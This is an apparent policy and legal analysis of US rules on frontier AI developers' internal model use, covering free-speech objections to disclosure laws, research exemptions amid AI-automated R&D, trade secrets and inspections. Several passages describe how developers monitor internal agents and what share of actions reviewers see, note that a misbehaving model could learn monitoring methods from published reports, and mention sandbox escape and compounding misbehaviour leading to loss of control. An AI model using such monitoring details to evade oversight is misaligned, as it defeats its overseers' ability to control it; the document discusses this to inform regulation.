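Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. However, it reasoned that the government can regulate code more freely than an essay because code also makes computers do things. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules for encryption were valid.

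Both men wanted to publish text that other people could read, and neither court held that running a program is speech. The *Bernstein* majority expressly denied that all software is expressive, adding that "much of it surely is not". Also in 2000, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, considered a program that gave currency traders signals to buy and sell. Its seller marketed the signals as something to follow mechanically, and the court refused to treat them as protected speech because they worked like commands to a machine. The argument for protection is weaker still when an AI agent starts a training run or changes a file on a server, since its commands go to an actual machine and may have no human reader.

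Courts look at whether a law targets a message or an effect. A law aimed at effects can stand even if it incidentally burdens expression, as long as it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and goes little further than necessary. A law that forbade Anthropic to publish a paper on how Mythos Preview finds software flaws would restrict expression and would probably fail, while one that stopped the company from giving an unmonitored copy of the model administrator access to its servers would restrict conduct. Publishing a model's weights falls somewhere in between, because researchers share weights to exchange knowledge, but nobody can read billions of numbers the way they read source code.

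In its June 2026 order against Anthropic, the Commerce Department used the same export-control power that Bernstein had challenged, and the order had some of the faults that had troubled the *Bernstein* majority. But to rely on *Bernstein*, Anthropic would first have had to show that letting an employee use a model is a form of expression. The department lifted the controls before any court had to decide that question.

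A more ambitious theory treats what a model produces as its developer's own speech. Elon Musk's xAI used it in April 2026 to challenge a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued that to comply, it would have to redesign or retrain its Grok model, altering Grok's "expressive output" to fit the state's views on fairness, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. The federal government joined the case against Colorado but relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and did not make the speech claim, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*.

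This theory gives less support to a developer defending its internal use. Grok's output goes to the public, whereas a coding agent sends much of its output to other programs. The claim is stronger when an engineer asks a model a question and reads the answer, because the First Amendment also gives people some right to receive information. The law is unsettled even for public chatbots. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

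### How courts treat compulsory reports

The First Amendment protects people from having to speak as well as from being silenced. For a compulsory disclosure, US courts generally choose among three standards:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Most laws fail.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which the Supreme Court set out for commercial speech in *Central Hudson* (1980), the law has to advance a substantial interest directly and be no more extensive than necessary.
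- Under *Zauderer* (1985), a business has to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome.

*Zauderer* concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this. The court limited that precedent in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California wanted licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice was about the state's services and abortion is a controversial subject.

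The Ninth Circuit's approach at first changed little after *NIFLA*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019), a pro-business legal group, complained that the court still let governments compel any truthful commercial disclosure "reasonably related" to a substantial interest. The court has since become more demanding, at least when a state tries to compel opinions as well as facts.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Musk's social media company challenged a California law that made large platforms report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit concluded in September 2024 that the company was likely to win, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had filed a brief supporting the company. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made platforms describe their policies in the state's terms, and so implicitly take positions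 on what they should moderate. A few weeks earlier, it had treated another California law the same way, one that required online businesses to assess the harm their services might do to children and report it to the state in confidence. Even a confidential report to an official can therefore raise a First Amendment problem.

The Ninth Circuit limited these two 2024 rulings in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report and explain large price increases. Writing for the majority, Judge Lucy Koh attributed both rulings to the subjective, political nature of what the companies had to report. She listed ordinary reports that American law requires, such as tax filings and accounts of injuries caused by medical devices, and thought it would be wrong to presume that strict scrutiny applies to all of them.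 The court did not have to decide which standard governs reports to the government, because Oregon's law concerned products on sale. The judges could therefore classify the reports as commercial speech and uphold the law under intermediate scrutiny.

In February 2026, the drug manufacturers' trade association, PhRMA, asked the Supreme Court to take the case. PhRMA (2026) objects that the Ninth Circuit accepted the state's wish to correct "information asymmetries" as a sufficient interest on its own. This objection matters for AI because the main reason for requiring developers to report on internal use is to learn what they know.

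On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit again distinguished facts from forecasts, this time in a ruling on California's climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies must still report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court thought it probably unconstitutional to make companies report emissions by their suppliers and customers, or publish an assessment of the financial risks they face from climate change. The judges reasoned that such an assessment requires predictions about matters such as future legislation and lawsuits, and value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject.

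### A public framework and a confidential summary

Parts of the safety framework that SB 53 requires developers to publish are much like the emissions figures that survived. A company might state that outside experts test each model before staff use it widely, or that it keeps its weights on restricted servers. These statements describe the company's own operations, and anyone with access could check them.

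Other parts look more like the climate-risk reports. A developer has to explain how it will decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, as the state defines it. This requires prediction about a subject that has become political. California can answer that the developer writes its own framework and is free to conclude that the risk is tiny, but it shouldn't rely on that answer, since companies could reach their own conclusions about climate risk too.

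A better answer is that the two laws concern different risks. The climate assessments covered harm that outside events might do to the company, while a safety framework covers harm that the company's models might do to other people.

It is less clear whether a framework counts as commercial speech when it covers models that nobody can buy. Oregon's reports concerned drugs on sale. The emissions figures got the lower standard because they bear on investment and other transactions, but one of the three judges, Judge Bennett, disagreed. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, he thought that disclosures about a company do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. If his view prevailed, the parts of a framework on internal use would probably face strict scrutiny.

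California would have a better chance than usual of passing that test. Preventing a catastrophe is plainly a compelling interest. The court suggested voluntary disclosure and the state's own estimates as less burdensome ways to learn about emissions. But a state can't estimate what an unknown model is doing inside a company, and voluntary disclosure can be slow, as it was with OpenAI's GitHub incident. The judges also suggested regulating emissions directly. That would be an odd result for AI, because a developer that defeated a reporting duty might face a direct limit on its internal use instead.

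The confidential quarterly summary is easier to defend because the developer does not have to address the public. The Ninth Circuit cited with approval a 2011 decision about investment managers who had to report their holdings to the federal securities regulator every quarter. In that decision, a court in Washington applied a very lenient test to the reports that went only to the regulator. The main legal risk for California is the ruling on children's online safety, which also involved confidential risk assessments. But the law in that case made businesses judge which content might harm children, and the court feared that it turned them into censors. A summary of whether an internal agent could escape its sandbox involves no judgement about anyone's speech.

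Legislators could reduce the risk further by asking for facts, such as when staff began using a model, what it can access and which safeguards are running. They could also have the state publish the information. In a 1988 case about charity fundraisers, the Supreme Court preferred this to making the fundraisers recite the facts. Publication by the state might suit Illinois, where a developer will have to publish a summary of its auditor's findings even if it disagrees with them.

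### The xAI appeal and the laws nobody has tested

The closest pending case concerns AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of publicly available generative AI publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued, and in early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models, and applied intermediate scrutiny, although xAI had argued for the *Zauderer* standard. He found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but not the likelihood it needed for an injunction. As Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out, the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. The suit also includes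 a property claim over trade secrets.

Supporters of AB 2013 have also argued from the consumer's side. Whitmer and Rashkovich's *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* describes a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, urged a relaxed standard for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. These are good arguments for AB 2013, but they don't easily apply to a model that has no consumers.

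The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and cited the drug-pricing and climate decisions. They had published no ruling by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A victory for xAI would put SB 53's public framework in serious doubt, since it is easier to defend requiring a company to disclose facts about a product on sale than predictions about an internal one. A defeat for xAI would do less to help California defend the framework, because the court could base its ruling on customers' interests.

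No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A challenge could come from the federal government as well as from a developer. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The Justice Department then set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to a memorandum quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit, so courts there could rule differently on nearly identical duties.

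On the existing cases, the speech objections threaten possible rules roughly in this order, from most to least:

| Rule | Main speech objection | Likely strength in US courts |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to publish research or source code | Prior restraint | Strong |
| Public forecast of catastrophic risk | Compelled opinion | Moderate; strong if the report is not commercial speech |
| Public description of safeguards | Compelled speech | Moderate to weak |
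| Confidential factual report | Compelled speech | Weak |
| Licence to use a model internally | Running code is speech | Weak, unless it also restricts publication |
| Limit on what an internal agent can access | Running code is speech | Very weak |

More intrusive rules are not always easier to challenge under the First Amendment. Requiring a licence for internal use is among the most intrusive rules anyone has proposed, but a First Amendment challenge to it would be weak, and freedom of inquiry is a better argument against it in a legislature than in an American court. Requiring a public report is far less intrusive but more vulnerable to legal challenge. Courts have yet to decide whether a developer expresses anything by running a model for its own staff, or whether a report about a model with no customers can be commercial speech.

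## How AI-automated research changes the case for exempting research

Even where no constitution protects research, legislators often regulate it more lightly than production. The US Atomic Energy Act, for example, tells the nuclear regulator to impose only the minimum regulation it needs on research reactors, though they still require a licence. The usual reasons for going easy on research are practical:

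- It is small. A laboratory handles grams of a chemical where a factory handles tonnes.
- It is contained, so an accident mostly stays inside the building.
- People set its pace, and they have time to notice trouble and stop.
- It is reversible, because researchers can abandon an experiment that goes badly.
- Its value lies more in knowledge, which others can share, than in output that its owner sells.

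All five reasons for exempting research describe laboratories in which people do the work. In AI-automated research, models do a substantial share of the work of designing, coding, running or judging experiments. How far the reasons still apply depends partly on how much of that work the models do.

### How much of the work models do

Most available figures come from the developers. Anthropic has published the most, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026).

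| Measure | Result | Who made it and how |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code | Claude wrote over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Anthropic counted the lines merged to production that it could attribute to Claude |
| Staff output | A median estimate of about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, in March 2026 | Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams |
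| R&D Automation Index | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records |
| "Research intern" | OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have an automated one | OpenAI made the assessment itself |

The figure for merged code may be slightly low, since Anthropic cannot trace every line and other automatic tools produced some of the remainder. But it measures the writing of code more than research. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also thinks its staff overestimated their own speed-up in the poll.

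The index is more relevant, because it covers research as well as engineering. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work Anthropic measured was at AL3 or above, where the model at least collaborates, and none was at AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to rate AI-generated work is risky. If the method stayed the same, the rise since February is probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

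One outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave the evaluators a high degree of access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too, so access alone did not settle what the evidence showed.

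OpenAI's claim is harder to assess. It defines an "intern" as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had earlier set September 2026 as the target date for such a system, so OpenAI was judging whether it had met its own deadline. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's post that month on automating research also disclosed that it had paused some training after the Hugging Face attack.

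### Whether progress has sped up

Models can do much more of the work of AI research without AI progress speeding up by as much. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model launched in September 2026, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues judged that feedback loops in which better models help build still better ones were not yet self-sustaining.

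These findings are compatible with the eightfold rise in code. Anthropic explains the gap with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and k is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose coding took half of a project's time and is now eight times faster. The whole project is then only about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic says it has already reached one such limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

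Choosing what to investigate may be another limit. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must speed up code that trains a small AI model. Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real-world training gain, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

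Anthropic also tested models' judgement, using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked models for a better next step. A Claude judge, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time.

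Evidence from whole projects is mixed. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best result the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected the agents' results.

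This evidence weakens the claim that AI research is already accelerating beyond its developers' control. It provides less support for a research exemption, because the five reasons concern how people carry out research, which can change a great deal even if the pace of discovery does not increase.

### How the usual reasons hold up

The claim that research is small in scale is the easiest to check. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and together they made more than a billion decisions that month. That is larger than ordinary laboratory research. At this scale even very rare errors will happen often, although scale alone does not make research dangerous, as large physics experiments show.

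How well research is contained depends on the developer. Pistillo suggests that controlled conditions may be one reason why the law regulates scientific research less strictly, since an accident would do less harm. The EU chemicals guidance he cites gives examples such as letting only qualified people use a substance and collecting the waste. Anthropic has a rough equivalent, an automatic monitor that checks every action by these agents before it takes effect. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total, though many of the blocked actions may have been harmless. The monitor shows that a developer can contain automated research to some extent, but OpenAI's July test shows that a developer may also fail to do so. A law that exempts research because it is contained therefore has to require that containment rather than rely on each company's usual practices.

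The human pace of research has changed most. Anthropic has a second system that reviews the agents' transcripts afterwards. Mint reports that this system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of the most serious to people. According to Business Today, only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people see roughly one in every one to two million this way. Engineers see more of the work when they direct agents and read proposed changes to the code. But an automated reviewer now reads those changes too, and one employee quoted by Anthropic said that on days when everything broke, they had no idea what they had been doing, which a researcher running an experiment by hand would know.

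Mistakes in code are easier to reverse than mistakes in models. Engineers can usually undo a bad change, and agents may help them do it faster. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. A developer can also delete a flawed model, but only after discovering the flaw, and by then the model may have produced code or training data for its successor. Anthropic describes one possible future in which today's rare misbehaviour compounds from one generation of models to the next until people lose control, but gives no evidence that this has started.

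Only some of this work is done mainly for knowledge. The study of weak supervisors produced a finding that Anthropic published and other researchers can test, while an agent that cuts training costs mainly serves its owner. Kwon and Casper add that internal use comes before release, so choices that nobody outside the company can examine determine which products exist later, and when. The same is true of any company's research department, but a faster one makes more of these choices before anyone outside can respond.

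Together, these changes undermine the case for a blanket research exemption for large developers, but not the case for exempting a university group that trains small models in a sealed environment and reads the results itself.

### Operation and research at once

Exemptions for research depend on being able to tell research from operation. Kwon and Casper argue that when a developer uses a model to build its successor, the model is both in operation and part of research. For example, an agent might spend a night testing ways to make training more efficient, then add the best one to the company's code. The agent is in operation because it is doing the job it was built for and the company relies on the result. It is also part of research because it is running experiments, and the record of its work may help the company improve the agent itself.

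A clause that exempts "research" would cover all of this if a company could qualify by calling its work research. It would then protect the use that worries critics most, in which a capable model with wide permissions shapes the next model. An exemption for work done solely for research, such as the EU's for scientific models, is narrower, but someone must still determine the work's purpose. Pistillo gives the example of an AI system that devises and tests a new way for models to learn. That work could be pure science when it is done and the basis of a commercial model a year later, after the developer has adopted the method.

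American nuclear law addresses a milder version of this problem by letting a research reactor do some commercial work and keep its lighter licence, provided that the work stays below a set share of its annual costs. A similar share would be difficult to calculate for a developer's agents, because they sell nothing directly and the same hour of computing can count as both research and commercial work.

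Kwon and Casper concede that an exemption could also be too narrow, which may burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. One option is the functional threshold they describe, which depends on what a system does rather than how it is labeled. Another is to write the original reasons for exempting research into the exemption. Research would qualify if it used little computing power, ran in a sealed environment, and had a person review the results before they influenced a product. Most academic work would qualify easily, but an agent that rewrote production training code overnight would not, even if its owner called it research.

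### The reply that faster research is still research

Defenders of the exemption can reply that none of this shows that automation hurts anybody. Laboratories have used robots to handle samples and machines to sequence DNA for decades, and legislators still treated the work as research. A developer that hired ten times as many scientists would also still be doing research. On this view, the law should deal with theft, break-ins and sabotage directly, as in Perault's argument for regulating uses.

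The reply is right that automation alone is a poor reason to forbid anything. A company may be no more dangerous than before if its agents work well, in a sealed system, on problems people have chosen. Even an AI system that could fully build its own successor would not change everything at once. Anthropic itself expects that the slowest steps elsewhere, such as learning what a drug does over decades, would still limit how quickly most people's lives change.

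The comparison with hiring is weaker because ten times as many scientists would also mean ten times as many people who could notice a problem, argue about it and, if necessary, report it to the authorities. California's law protects certain employees who do so, and Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. Using agents instead of those scientists increases the amount of research without adding people who could report problems. A developer can fairly answer that its logs record the agents' actions more fully than any laboratory notebook, but the developer owns those logs.

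The reply is therefore a strong argument against banning research, or requiring a licence for it, merely because it is automated. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to report, because outsiders need to know how the work is organised to judge whether the old reasons for leniency still apply.

### Reporting on automation itself

Existing state laws do not directly require developers to report how much of their research is done by AI models. California's quarterly summaries cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and a developer could assess that risk without reporting this share. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the state will still need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

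The most detailed proposal is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would add a federal reporting duty for developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

ARI borrows the timetable from the reports that American public companies make to the securities regulator. A developer would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research. The quarterly filing would report:

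- the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work, in each of four broad categories of research activity
- the developer's own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the agents' work was worth, but only as a supplement
- how often people check the work, for example the share of autonomous outputs that a person examines
- whether human oversight meets a test fixed in advance.

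The test of oversight is the most useful part. It covers whether people can and do intervene before an agent's output enters the wider research process, whether the work arrives slowly enough for them to assess each action, whether supervisors have the information and resources to verify that a system is safe, and whether the review procedure leaves people in real control of decisions. An engineer who approved hundreds of changes an hour would count as a reviewer in a simple tally but would fail this test.

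The filings would be confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests. The public would see only summaries for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, and a periodic government report combining the developers' figures. The regulator could examine a developer whose filing raised concerns. It could penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, but not a truthful disclosure alone, so a developer could report full automation without breaking this rule.

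ARI gives three reasons for singling out this kind of research. First, automation could speed up every other danger, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and move faster than the regulator's cycle of standards and inspections. Second, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so reporting is easier to set up early. Third, the filings would provide evidence on whether automated research accelerates itself or stalls. The third reason is the strongest because it doesn't assume either outcome. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that the feedback loops in automated research are not self-sustaining, a few years of filings should show it and could support lighter rules.

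Some of the measurements would be less objective than they look. If an agent decides to start an enormous training run, it is unclear whether the whole run counts as autonomous work or only the decision, so one developer might report 5% and another 60% for nearly the same practice. Computing power is also a poor guide to importance, since a small change to the training code can matter more than weeks of routine experiments. The developer would make the first judgement about what is "material", as under the EU's rules on changes to a model. ARI would leave such details to later rulemaking.

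Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a shared list of AI research tasks, modelled on the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. Developers could sort their usage logs into tasks such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next", and report on each separately. A regulator could then distinguish a company whose agents do most of the coding from one whose agents also choose the research, which it could not do from a single figure like 26%. Epoch AI cautions that such a list would not be enough on its own to monitor or forecast automation.

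## Trade secrets and inspection

A filing detailed enough to show how a developer automates its research would also interest its competitors, so companies object to reporting duties on property grounds as well as free speech grounds. US law gives them some support, since it treats trade secrets as property and protects business premises from unreasonable searches.

### What a report could give away

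Charnock and colleagues list several kinds of sensitive information. News of a training run can alert rivals to a product well before its release. The share of computing power used for internal work reveals research strategy. A description of where models help in the training process could reveal a workflow, or a novel use. Details of monitors and filters could show an attacker how to get past them.

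The harm from disclosure depends on who learns the information. A rival could copy a method, or learn that an approach works without having to test it. Charnock and colleagues also worry that public news of a shift toward internal research could push competitors to speed up their own, which would harm others as well as the developer.

A spy would especially want to know which employees can access the weights and what the monitors miss. Delaney and colleagues raise a less familiar concern, that a misbehaving AI model could learn from a published report how its developer monitors it. They doubt that internal models are easier to steal than released ones, but think a wider gap between the two would make internal models more attractive targets.

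Developers' reports are meant for the government, so the risk to trade secrets comes after officials receive them. One break-in at an agency could expose several developers' secrets at once, and an official could later take a job with a rival. Officials could also use the information against a company in an unrelated dispute. Keeping reports confidential does not prevent such use, so the law would also have to limit what officials may do with them.

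Developers also fear embarrassment, which is not a ground for redaction under SB 53. But the same fact can be both embarrassing and commercially valuable. For example, disclosing that engineers reviewed only a tenth of the changes to a company's training code would alarm the public and also interest rivals.

### When forced disclosure is a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court applied this to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and objected when Congress let the agency publish some of the data and use it in assessing competitors' products. The court held that trade secrets are property if state law recognises them as such, and that disclosure can destroy their value.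 Whether disclosure was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data:

- Before October 1972, the statute did not guarantee confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and there was no taking.
- From then until September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking.
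- After that, companies knew in advance how the agency could use and disclose their data. Monsanto could accept those terms in exchange for registration, so again there was no taking.

The third period suggests that a legislature can avoid paying by announcing its terms beforehand. But Monsanto got permission to sell pesticides in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the court refused to extend this reasoning to raisin growers who had to give up part of their crop, because selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government grants.

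A developer that only uses its model internally isn't seeking permission to sell anything. A state could argue that frontier models are more like pesticides than raisins, but its case would be stronger if disclosure were a condition of a licence. In this respect, an approval rule might be easier to defend than a disclosure rule.

The closest recent ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), on Oregon's drug-pricing law, which lets the state publish a company's trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The property-law blog Inverse Condemnation recounts that a district court held that publication would be a taking, although Oregon had never published any trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit reversed.

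The judges applied the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which FindLaw summarises as weighing the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action. They found that none of these factors helped the drug companies. Judge Bea, who dissented on free speech, agreed on the property claim because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception. PhRMA told the Supreme Court that on this reasoning a drug manufacturer could never bring a takings claim. That may be an overstatement, because the Ninth Circuit was considering a challenge to the whole law, not to the publication of a particular secret.

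California, unlike Oregon, tells developers in SB 53 that their internal-use summaries will stay confidential. Under *Monsanto*, publishing a summary filed on those terms could be a taking. California could still require publication of future summaries, but it might have to pay for releasing the old ones.

### xAI's property claim

In December 2025, xAI sued over AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The law firm Goodwin (2026) explains that xAI regards the compulsory summary as an uncompensated taking because developers invest heavily in finding good data.

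Judge Bernal found in March 2026 that xAI's claim was unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled" (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). He accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets, but criticised xAI for arguing in general and abstract terms. The marketing news site PPC Land explains that xAI had to show that the particular information it would have to publish met the legal definition of a trade secret. Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without going to court, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that nobody can comply without losing secrets.

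The ruling allowed xAI to try again with better evidence, and xAI's appeal was still undecided in late November, according to Popular AI. The Ninth Circuit's drug-pricing decision also rejected a property claim, which is not an encouraging precedent for xAI.

A developer that challenged SB 53 would face the same demand for specifics. It would have to identify the secret, at least to a judge under seal, and explain why redaction was not enough to protect it. But AB 2013 requires only a summary of training data, so even a final defeat for xAI would be weak evidence of how courts would treat a law that required developers to hand over a model's weights.

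### When officials may enter

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches covers offices and data centres as well as homes. If a business refuses entry to a safety inspector, the inspector normally needs a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court made these warrants fairly easy to get by allowing judges to approve routine inspections that follow a neutral plan, without evidence that anyone has broken the law.

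*New York v. Burger* (1987) allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. Police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law on vehicle dismantling and found stolen cars. The court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit their time, place and scope tightly enough to substitute for a warrant.

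The court kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The court struck down the rule because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. It noted that it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards), and said that hotels do not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

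Frontier AI arguably does pose such a risk, but it is probably still too lightly regulated for *Burger* to apply. The industry would not need a long history of regulation, however. In a 1981 case about mines, the court reasoned that if such a history were required, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. Kwon and Casper point out that nuclear facilities have federal inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Congress could make a stronger case for similar inspections of AI companies if it first passed a detailed licensing law.

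A government might demand a confidential summary, a copy of the weights, or entry for an inspector, and these cases apply very differently to each.

**A confidential summary** raises the fewest legal problems. The developer writes it, no inspector enters the developer's offices, and the agency does not publish it. The Supreme Court has let agencies demand reports from companies since at least 1950, as long as the demand is relevant and not too vague. *Patel* is not much of an obstacle either, because California can collect a penalty under SB 53 only by suing, which gives the developer a hearing before it pays.

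**Handing over model weights** is riskier. SB 53 does not require it, but the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy demand the weights. If the department tested a copy and kept it secret, the developer would probably struggle to show a taking under *Monsanto*, which concerned disclosure and use for competitors' benefit. The developer would have a much better claim if officials published the weights or an intelligence agency used the model in its own operations. Compensation could reach billions of dollars, but it would not recover a copy that a spy had stolen from the department.

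Officials can avoid much of the risk to trade secrets by testing the model on the developer's own machines. The EU AI Act similarly lets the European Commission request access to a model through a software interface, though the Commission can also request source code.

**An inspector on site** needs the developer's consent or a warrant unless *Burger* applies. The Takings Clause should rarely be an obstacle to inspections. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers access to their land, but said that health and safety inspections are generally not takings.

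An on-site inspection may protect trade secrets better than a long written report, because the sensitive files can stay where they are. But an inspector may also see a lot of material unrelated to safety, so the law would need to specify which systems and records the inspection covers.

### The confidentiality rules

Under *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025), a developer can redact the documents it publishes but must send its internal-use summaries to OES, which has to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. New York's rules are similar. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (Public.Law, 2026) has nearly the same redaction clause, and *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) covers the confidential reports.

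| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redacting published documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other law | The same | Under the Code of Practice, protection of security measures and sensitive commercial information |
| Duties when redacting | Describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow; keep the original for five years | The same | Publish a summary where necessary to deal with systemic risk |
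| Reports to officials | Internal-use summaries are confidential | Internal-use summaries are confidential | Officials must protect trade secrets and source code |
| Public-records requests | Summaries are exempt | Summaries are exempt | Exception for commercial interests, unless a public interest overrides it |
| Passing reports on | Incident reports and employees' reports, to the legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | Incident reports and internal-use summaries, to other government bodies | Among EU and national authorities; to foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements |

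California's clause on passing reports to other agencies does not mention internal-use summaries. Kwon and Casper read it as covering reports in general, but the wording supports a narrower reading. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) mentions only incident reports. This is a serious omission in a law meant to prevent catastrophes, because on the narrower reading OES might receive an alarming summary and have no clear power under that clause to show it to federal cybersecurity officials unless an incident had already occurred.

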